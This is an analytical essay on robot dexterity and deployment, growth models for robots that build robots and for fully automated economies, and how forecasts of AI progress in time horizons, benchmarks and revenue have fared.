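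The test was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the speed of the line. If 96% is the success rate for a single part, a robot that has to pick ten parts would pick all ten correctly only 66% of the time. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots already working in warehouses are more than 99% reliable, and perhaps 99.9%. To reach 99.9%, the Mercedes robots would have to fail 40 times less often.

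Google DeepMind also tested the new model on more than 200 tasks in laboratories. 智东西 lists some of the largest gains over an earlier model.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Move a hanging mug to a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
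| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

General-purpose language models can now control robots without special training in movement. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, then tried the task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

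Success varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. Real objects would probably be even harder to handle, because the simulator only approximates friction and contact.

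Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. Speed is another obstacle. Kai Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly led a robot-control benchmark ahead of specialised models, but had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement.

Few of these abilities have reached ordinary workplaces. Of the 14 tasks that Rivière and Denain examined in February 2026, only warehouse picking and underwater navigation were in full commercial use. Food delivery and carrying people around buildings were at the pilot stage. The other ten, including folding laundry, cleaning a kitchen and assembling furniture, were still in laboratories.

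### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that most companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he writes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long as usual to light a match, despite seeing it clearly.

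Brooks adds that earlier successes in AI depended on capturing the right signals. Speech recognition began with decades of work on recording and processing sound, and image recognition with similar work on cameras. There is no comparable body of work on touch. If he is right, training robots on more video would produce an S-curve that levels off well below human dexterity, even if the scaling law looks smooth before then.

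One reply is that people can steer robots through many delicate tasks by watching a screen, without any touch feedback, so vision must be enough for those tasks, at least at the operators' speed and reliability. Physical Intelligence's robots have turned a key in a lock without sensing force, although they succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across a set of similarly difficult tasks and worked about five times slower than a person. Google's results with bows and cardigans also show robots handling soft objects far better than before.

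Others answer that robots can have touch sensors. Amazon describes Vulcan, which picks and stows a wide range of items in its warehouses, as its first robot with a sense of touch. Vulcan weakens any claim that robots cannot become dexterous, but it supports Brooks's claim that touch matters. A direct test would be to train the same robot on the same tasks with and without touch data. If touch data removed most of the remaining failures, buying sensors would be cheaper than trying to fix those failures by collecting more video.

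### Is there a growth curve yet?

Robots have clearly improved, but no published series of general manipulation results is long enough to show whether their progress is accelerating. Testing for acceleration requires at least three comparable measurements of performance, and preferably many more.

Google's two sets of results do not yet form a trend, because Google must have changed either the comparison model or the test between them. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives July's model a score of 32% on a dustpan task, while the earlier model in November's comparison scored zero at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The large jumps in November are also weak evidence about the pace of improvement, because they are jumps in percentage scores.

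Artificial Analysis has published only one round of its simulated test, which isn't enough to show a trend. The growth in robot datasets is easier to see, but data is an input and doesn't measure how well robots perform. METR's comparison of fields found a much slower trend in self-driving, which has a longer record, than in software.

AI may nevertheless speed up robotics. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 program a robot dog to do tasks that human teams had attempted the previous August. On every task that at least one team had completed, the model finished at least ten times faster. Faster programming and better simulators should let engineers try more ideas, but they still have to test those ideas on real machines.

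Such tests take longer as robots improve, because failures become rare. Researchers would need about 23,000 attempts with each robot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 99.8% of the time from one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. At a minute per attempt, each robot would have to run continuously for 16 days. Companies with robots at work could provide this evidence most easily by publishing the average time between human interventions, which, unlike a success rate, has no upper limit.

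## Could robots that build robots and chips make growth compound?

Robots that could do factory work reliably could help make more robots and the chips that AI runs on. Such physical loops improve the machines or add to their number, while the software loop speeds up research run on existing chips.

AI can help engineers design better chips, which in turn can improve AI. This loop needs little construction because existing factories can make many of the new designs, but each round takes time because engineers must test the design and a factory must produce it. In a second loop, better AI can bring in revenue to pay for more chip plants and power stations and help plan them, but people still have to build them. In a third, robots would make more robots and build the factories, mines and power stations that robot production needs. Only this third loop would remove the need for human workers,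 who can't be manufactured as robots can.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought expect an industrial explosion to go through three phases: AI first directs human labour, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally factories build products with atomic precision. The first phase could begin before robots are dexterous, because an AI that can plan a job can tell a person what to do. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for output doubling every week. At that rate, output would grow 4.5 quadrillion-fold in a year, so limited natural resources would soon end such growth.

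Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason to agree is that software improvements get harder to find, while a second factory can be a copy of the first and needs no new ideas.

### How fast could robots multiply?

Let s be the share of robots that make robots, and d the share that wear out each year. Let c be the work needed to make one robot and its share of the factories and equipment, measured in robot-years. The growth rate of the stock is then

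g = s/c − d

If building a robot takes one robot-year of work (c = 1), half of all robots build robots and 20% wear out each year, the stock grows at a rate of 0.3 a year and doubles in ln 2/0.3 = 2.3 years. An average robot lasts five years and spends half of that time building robots, so it builds 2.5 in its life, and the stock grows as long as that number is above one.

The table gives the doubling time for other values, with wear kept at 20%.

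| Work to make one robot | 25% of robots make robots | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 robot-years | 2.3 years | 10 months | 5 months |
| 1 robot-year | 13.9 years | 2.3 years | 10 months |
| 2 robot-years | Stock shrinks | 13.9 years | 2.3 years |

Halving the work has the same effect as doubling the share of robots that do it, but the share cannot exceed 100%, while better methods can keep reducing the work. Durability matters less in the central case. Robots that lasted twice as long would cut the doubling time from 2.3 years to 1.7, while halving the work would cut it to 10 months.

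Much of the work goes into the equipment. If building a robot took 0.1 robot-years of work and building its share of everything else took 0.9, eliminating the work of building the robot itself would shorten the doubling time only from 2.3 years to 1.9.

The formula also assumes that new robots join the workforce immediately. If they join T years after work on them begins, the growth rate satisfies

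g = (s/c)e^(−gT) − d

because the robots finished today come from the smaller workforce of T years ago.

| Work to make one robot | Doubling time, no delay | Doubling time, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 robot-year | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.5 robot-years | 10 months | 2.1 years |
| 0.1 robot-years | 1.7 months | 10 months |

Cutting the work to a tenth makes the stock double 16 times as fast if there is no delay, but only five times as fast if there is a two-year delay. Once robots work quickly, growth depends mostly on the time spent waiting for permits, deliveries and tests. A two-year delay for every robot is pessimistic, though, since an existing factory can turn out new robots in much less time.

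### When one input cannot be multiplied

Suppose that 100,000 robots start to multiply as in the central case, but each new one needs a part that suppliers can make only 100,000 times a year. For 2.3 years the limit has no effect. The stock then reaches 200,000, which is enough robots to use every part. From that point,

dR/dt = M − dR

where R is the number of robots and M is the yearly supply of parts. The stock grows by 60,000 in the first year or so after that, then more and more slowly, and never passes M/d = 500,000. Its next doubling takes 5.5 years instead of 2.3. If robots never wore out, the stock would grow by 100,000 every year, which is linear growth. If the limit were a fixed total, such as enough electricity for 200,000 robots, growth would stop there.

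Whether an industrial explosion is plausible therefore depends on whether any necessary input is truly fixed. Manufacturers can often find a substitute for a scarce material or pay more to extract it. They have fewer options if the scarce input is human skill.

### How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates c for an entire economy using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can expand.

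The idea is easiest to see with a single product. Suppose each unit of yearly output uses up m units of materials and requires b units of plant and robots, and a share d of the plant wears out each year. If the economy reinvests everything it can, it grows at a rate of

g = (1 − m)/b − d

With invented values of 0.5 for m, 0.6 for b and 0.1 for d, output doubles in about 11 months. The full calculation covers all the industries together, so that each makes enough for the others to keep growing.

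Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 would double its physical output roughly every year. With construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth, because they make up a small fraction of output. Mining is only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would not slow growth much either. Replacing fossil fuels at today's production costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

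Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. More factories would also be of little use without people to work in them. Binder's calculation assumes that AI can already do human cognitive work and that suitable robots would soon follow, which would remove that limit. Laboratory robots still fail at many ordinary tasks, so the calculation estimates how fast the economy could grow after full automation, without predicting when that will happen.

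Growth would also be slower during the transition than at its final rate. Starting from today's factories, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Binder expects investors to pay for this because robots would be so profitable. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would recover its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of work around the clock. A robot working at a fifth of human speed would take seven months, which is still an excellent return if it can do the job without help.

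### The weak-links argument

The economist Charles Jones, whose equation Epoch AI used to estimate returns to research, thinks growth will accelerate much more slowly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the links.

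Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the argument. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share q of spending, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − q))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table gives the resulting increase in output.

| Elasticity σ | All software (2% of GDP) | All cognitive labour (a third of GDP) |
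|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. At that value, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth, because the physical work would still take as long as before.

Binder replies that workers replaced by machines can move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, which would take 4.3 years at one doubling a year. The formula above leaves this out because it holds labour in every other task constant. In a simple case where people once did all the tasks and σ is 0.3, perfectly automating 95% of them raises output 3.6-fold if nobody moves. If everyone moves to the remaining 5%, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many workers, and output rises 72-fold.

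So the dispute is partly about whether people can change jobs. Moving staff from a closed packing line to an open one is easy, but few accountants could quickly learn to install equipment in a chip plant. Even if anyone could do any job, the gain would be finite unless machines eventually took over the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with workers free to move and automation helping to produce new ideas. In one version, machines across the economy keep improving as they have in American private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other version, all machines improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some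 essential tasks always need people. This version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, roughly twice the actual rate, so 2060 is best read as 40 years after machines start improving that quickly.

These simulations depend on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks people had automated in each period, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. If the true automation rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

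The simulations also fix investment at 20% of output, a share Binder expects to rise. In the robot table, cutting the share of robots that make robots from 100% to 25% lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14 years. A slow acceleration therefore results partly from assuming that people keep consuming most of what they produce. That assumption is reasonable while workers are scarce, but much less reasonable once factories can make their own workers.

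### Why Epoch AI's model predicts faster growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a model of how computing power improves AI, a model of automation, and a model of investment decisions in the economy. Because AI workers run on chips, their number can grow through investment far faster than the human population.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the model's default settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which they call explosive, requires AI to be able to do 50–70% of tasks. They then added three obstacles: AI developers who capture only part of the value they create, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who cannot change jobs. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around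 full automation.

GATE's tasks are easier to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti's. Its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, at which infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by 87% instead of 19%. But this explains only part of the difference, because Potlogea and Ho report that much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent rapid growth in their model. The rest comes largely from investment. In GATE, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion pledged for OpenAI's Stargate project. Investors spent far less, so either they missed an extraordinary opportunity or the model leaves out something they know about.

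Robotics is a likely explanation for the gap. GATE does not model the robots needed for manual tasks, and Potlogea and Ho name the cost of automating physical work as one possible reason. They also think the model's forecast of 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely to be right. Epoch AI's earlier review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, also says the cost of robotic hardware is unclear, but argues that automation in less than ten years could produce a surge in growth even if some tasks still needed people.

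GATE is better evidence that partial automation can speed up growth than that the speed-up is near. Jones and Tonetti have the stronger argument for the years when robots can do only some physical jobs. Their slow path would be hard to defend if robots could do nearly all physical jobs.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

The number of industrial robots is growing much more slowly than in any of the fast scenarios. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, which raised the number in use by 9% to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate the stock doubles in eight years. In the robot formula's terms, new robots added about 13% to the stock and wear removed about 4%. Wear is much lower than the 20% in the central case, so growth is slow because the world makes so few robots. The federation forecasts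 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, an increase of about 7% a year.

People still do most factory work. In November, the International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, or one for every 66 people. Even in South Korea, which has the most at 1,066 per 10,000, factories employ about nine people for each robot. If the number of robots worldwide kept growing at 9% a year and factory employment stayed the same, the world average would take about 23 years to reach South Korea's current level. These figures cover all manufacturing. Chip plants may need fewer people on the production floor, but they also need people to build them, maintain them and supply their equipment.

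Shipments of humanoid robots are growing far faster, from a tiny base. CGTN's *IDC report* (2026) puts 2025 shipments at about 18,000, six times as many as the year before, and revenue at about $440 million, for an average price of about $24,000. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for around $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Price is evidently not the main obstacle to using them in factories.

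Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts shipments at more than 22,000 for the first half of 2026. The total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), which uses Counterpoint's figures. Other counts differ widely. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report that puts first-half shipments for China alone at almost twice Counterpoint's world total.

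Shipments that quadruple in a year double every six months, which is faster than Binder's automated economy grows. But people are making these robots, with money from customers and investors, so the growth is not evidence that robots are building other robots. Counterpoint found that entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half. Manufacturing accounted for 13%, or about 2,900 robots, and only some of those could have been making other robots. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports another firm's estimate that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%. The two estimates can be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that perform for shoppers.

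Forecasters do not expect self-replication this decade. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which means sales would almost double every year. That would still be fewer than the number of industrial robots forecast for 2029 and far fewer than the tens of millions in Binder's scenario.

Construction would slow the physical loops even with better robots. A new chip plant commonly takes two years or more to build and equip, at least as long as a gigawatt-scale data centre. Robots could shorten the building work, but manufacturers also have to make the plant's specialised machines, and a delay in any one of them can hold up the whole plant.

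### Which loop could act first?

Better software can take effect first because a company can run an improved program on all its existing chips almost immediately. Better chip designs come next, since existing factories can produce them. More chip plants and power stations take years to build, and robots have to become reliable before they can build them. AI already seems to be speeding up some software research, but no robot factory yet runs and expands without people.

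The order of arrival does not determine which loop matters most. A software loop with returns to research below 1 slows down on a fixed stock of chips, but it keeps going if the stock grows. Suppose AI does all the research and its chips increase at a steady rate h. Software efficiency then settles into exponential growth at a rate of

rh/(1 − r)

If the number of chips doubles every 2.3 years, as the number of robots does in the central case, software efficiency doubles every seven months when r is 0.8 and every 2.3 years when r is 0.5. Physical growth could therefore sustain a software feedback loop that would otherwise slow down.

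Better software can in turn speed up the physical loop. If better AI halved the work robots need to build one another, the central estimate of the doubling time would fall from 2.3 years to 10 months, and further improvements would shorten it again. Growth would then be superexponential until construction delays or a fixed input stopped the doubling time from falling.

If r is above 1 and experiments need few extra chips, software could advance rapidly for a while without any new factories. AI might then become very capable while robots were still scarce, and would have to rely on human workers to build them. This matches Davidson and MacAskill's first phase, in which output could rise before robots could build more robots, but only as far as the supply of workers allowed.

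## Whose forecasts have been right?

Since 2025, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in software and mathematics. Several chose the right kind of curve for software but assumed too low a growth rate. Forecasts of driverless cars were too optimistic for over a decade.

A forecast can test an assumption about growth only if it has a number and a date, its author explained the assumption, and someone has measured the outcome. Some of the best-known forecasts do not meet these conditions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026. Nobody can score either date until such a system exists, and the median does not show which growth curve the forecasters assumed.

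### Forecasts that were too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

Todd's own record is one of the clearest examples. In August 2025, he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

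He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated gains at low scores. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as more like a rise from 10% to 12%, but it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both roughly double the odds of success.

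Forecasts about research mathematics were off by much more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. He had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wider gap between answering hard test questions and having new ideas. A better growth curve would not have corrected that expectation, which was about what test scores mean.

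Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey. Their median forecasts for AI benchmarks were fairly accurate.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
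| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing code) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |

These respondents were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even threefold growth from the correct starting figure would have given only $19 billion. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue for 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion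 in July.

Forecasters have long underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they may have begun to underestimate revenue only more recently. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

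AI appears to have reached an eight-hour time horizon later than one forecast and earlier than another. Early in 2025, Greenblatt thought there were reasonably compelling arguments that AI could reach it by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon that month was only about 2 hours 17 minutes. In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended METR's exponential trend in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, and predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's central estimate passed eight hours in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, although the uncertainty interval started at 5.3 hours. That was six months after Greenblatt's fast scenario and about four months before Schrittwieser's deadline.

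Greenblatt's plausible case had allowed for too much progress, but it came without a probability, so it was not strictly a wrong forecast. In August 2025, after a slower half-year than expected, Greenblatt cut the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Greenblatt also expected the horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, around the start of 2028. From GPT-5's level, that rate gives about 16 hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues found about 40. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours in March 2027, about ten months earlier than Greenblatt expected.

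Cotra made a similar mistake with a better-documented forecast. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra set her median forecast at 24 hours in case the recent speed-up continued. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too conservative. At METR's November rate, the horizon passed 24 hours in about early September, nearly four months earlier than she had forecast.

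Cotra's stated uncertainty held up better than her median forecast. She had given the horizon a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours, so a 40-hour result in November was surprising but not extraordinary. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours by the end of the year may prove too high, because six more weeks of growth at METR's rate would bring the horizon to only about 50 hours. The technology journalist Timothy Lee was still forecasting too slow a pace in April, when he calculated in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) that doublings every six or seven months would bring week-long tasks within reach in 2027.

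Cotra also set ten practical milestones for 2026, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. In August, she scored them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. AI systems had beaten a Pokémon game and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably made a passable visual novel, and had done mathematics worthy of a top journal, though perhaps without writing it up well enough to publish. Her probabilities implied five successes for the year, or about three by mid-August at an even pace, so these four fit the lower end of her 30–50% estimate. AI had not organised a 100-guest wedding, and she found no clear case of it organising even a child's birthday party.

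Schrittwieser's other forecast for 2026, that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of the year, looks weaker. He relied partly on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of well-specified professional tasks, and he may be right about work of that kind. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

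### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI research accelerating until it produces superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimates that events have moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would begin after about 32 months (21/0.65), in late 2027, and end in mid-2029.

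The overall figure depends on how the AI Futures Project combined the scores. It averaged categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75%. Results varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

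By August, the figure had risen to 70–90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The rise may be partly because the new grading dropped the old benchmark predictions, on which the scenario had done badly. The update also lists clear misses. China had not consolidated its AI projects, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had shown no progress.

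By November, *AI 2027* was far ahead of events on time horizons but behind them on revenue. The model behind it implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd considers six hours on track, and estimating the 80% horizon as a quarter of METR's 50% horizon gives ten. Reaching 120 hours would take about four more doublings, or more than a year at the present rate. The scenario also had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

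The speed of AI research matters most to the *AI 2027* scenario and is the hardest part to score. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. By Cotra's method, a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress implies software research is roughly 2.2 to 2.7 times as fast. The lower estimate of a 1.3-fold gain, based on METR's figures for all developers, would leave reality behind the scenario.

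This result was unlikely under the forecasters' own model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November at under 4%. All the forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

Their dates had already moved in both directions. According to FutureSearch, they drifted during 2025 towards the slower view that its own forecasters had held from the start, then "snapped back" in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because METR's trend had become steeper. Frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes, but a forecaster's reputation can then depend on which version people remember.

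The heads of AI companies were the main group Todd found too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. On that evidence, their forecasts were closer than the superforecasters', although a one-year delay can matter a great deal to anyone planning around a forecast.

Anthropic has made a more precise forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* quotes the company's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI", able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That deadline has not passed. AI's mathematical results would satisfy the description in only one discipline. Amodei's June 2026 essay allowed another year or two.

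### Scores by growth assumption

The table compares the forecasts that gave dates for AI's abilities. The timing errors for milestones that AI has not yet reached are estimates based on the assumption that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Growth assumption | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | Ge and colleagues: horizon levels off near 200 minutes | About 40 hours in November 2026 | Far too slow |
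| Steady exponential | Schrittwieser: 8 hours by mid-2026 | About 12 hours in February 2026 | About 4 months too slow |
| Steady exponential | Cotra: 24 hours by end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November 2026 | Nearly 4 months too slow |
| Steady exponential | Greenblatt: 80 hours around start of 2028 | About 40 hours in November 2026 | About 10 months too slow |
| Between the old trend and the new | Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025 | At least a year too slow |
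| Large jump in 2025 | Greenblatt's fast case: 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours | About 6 months too fast |
| Superexponential | *AI 2027*: 80% horizon of 120 hours by end of 2026 | 6–10 hours | More than a year too fast |

Forecasts of steady exponential growth came closest, though all those in the table predicted growth that was too slow. The superexponential forecast looked better a year ago. In February, the AI Futures Project found that the 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of its central trajectory. But a superexponential curve starts out much like an ordinary exponential, so early agreement is weak evidence that the doubling time will keep shrinking. The horizon had to double every two and a half months on average to get from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes to 120 hours, but it grew more slowly than that.

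The linear view is missing from the table because none of these forecasters made a dated prediction from it. A straight line through the ECI scores of o1-mini and GPT-5 gives 162.2 for June 2026, close to the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored. Nobody registered that forecast in advance, so it deserves less credit. But it shows that someone could have predicted steady gains on the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon, and been nearly right about both.

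### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that society may underestimate AI because people tend to expect change to be linear. Psychologists have found strong evidence of this tendency. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue exponential series shown as numbers or graphs. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave estimates below 10% of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their estimates.

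Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found the same error in a real case, when Americans in their study judged the spread of the coronavirus in March 2020 as if it were linear. Instructions to avoid the mistake raised people's estimates, unlike in the earlier experiments.

The same habit would produce a large error with AI. A straight line through the time horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025 reaches about six hours in November 2026, which is 15% of METR's figure. The habit could help explain why the general public expected too little progress, and it is also consistent with Todd's misreading of low benchmark scores.

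It does not explain the misses by Cotra and Greenblatt, who both extrapolated exponentials. They missed because a modest error in the doubling time compounds. Over the 15 months after GPT-5's release, doubling every 170 days multiplies the horizon by about 7, and doubling every 110 days multiplies it by about 19. A forecaster who understands exponential growth can therefore still be wrong by a factor of three if the trend has recently changed.

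### Driverless cars and robots

Forecasters of physical machines have made the opposite error. A reader commenting on Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled that Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy was about a year away. Rodney Brooks has kept a more careful record, publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and scoring them every year since.

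In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had considered them very pessimistic. He expects the dexterity of robots in practical use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but it is too early to score that prediction. Many of his predictions give the earliest year something could happen. Such a prediction can be right every year until the event occurs, which favours sceptics in a slow field.

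Brooks also takes into account apparent successes that depend on hidden human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis passed through more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals, but some stopped and requested confirmation from a person. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A count of cars with nobody at the wheel would not have shown this dependence. Brooks's key measure is how often people have to intervene, because he expects that to determine whether the services are profitable.

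The software and robotics records differ partly because people were forecasting different things. METR's main measure requires success only half the time, and a model that fails can usually try again. A driverless taxi has to succeed almost every time. If a car handled 99.9% of junctions without help, it would still need help on about one in ten trips through 100 junctions. Forecasts of driverless cars are also about a working service, which needs vehicles, support staff and permission to operate, while a software benchmark needs only a model.

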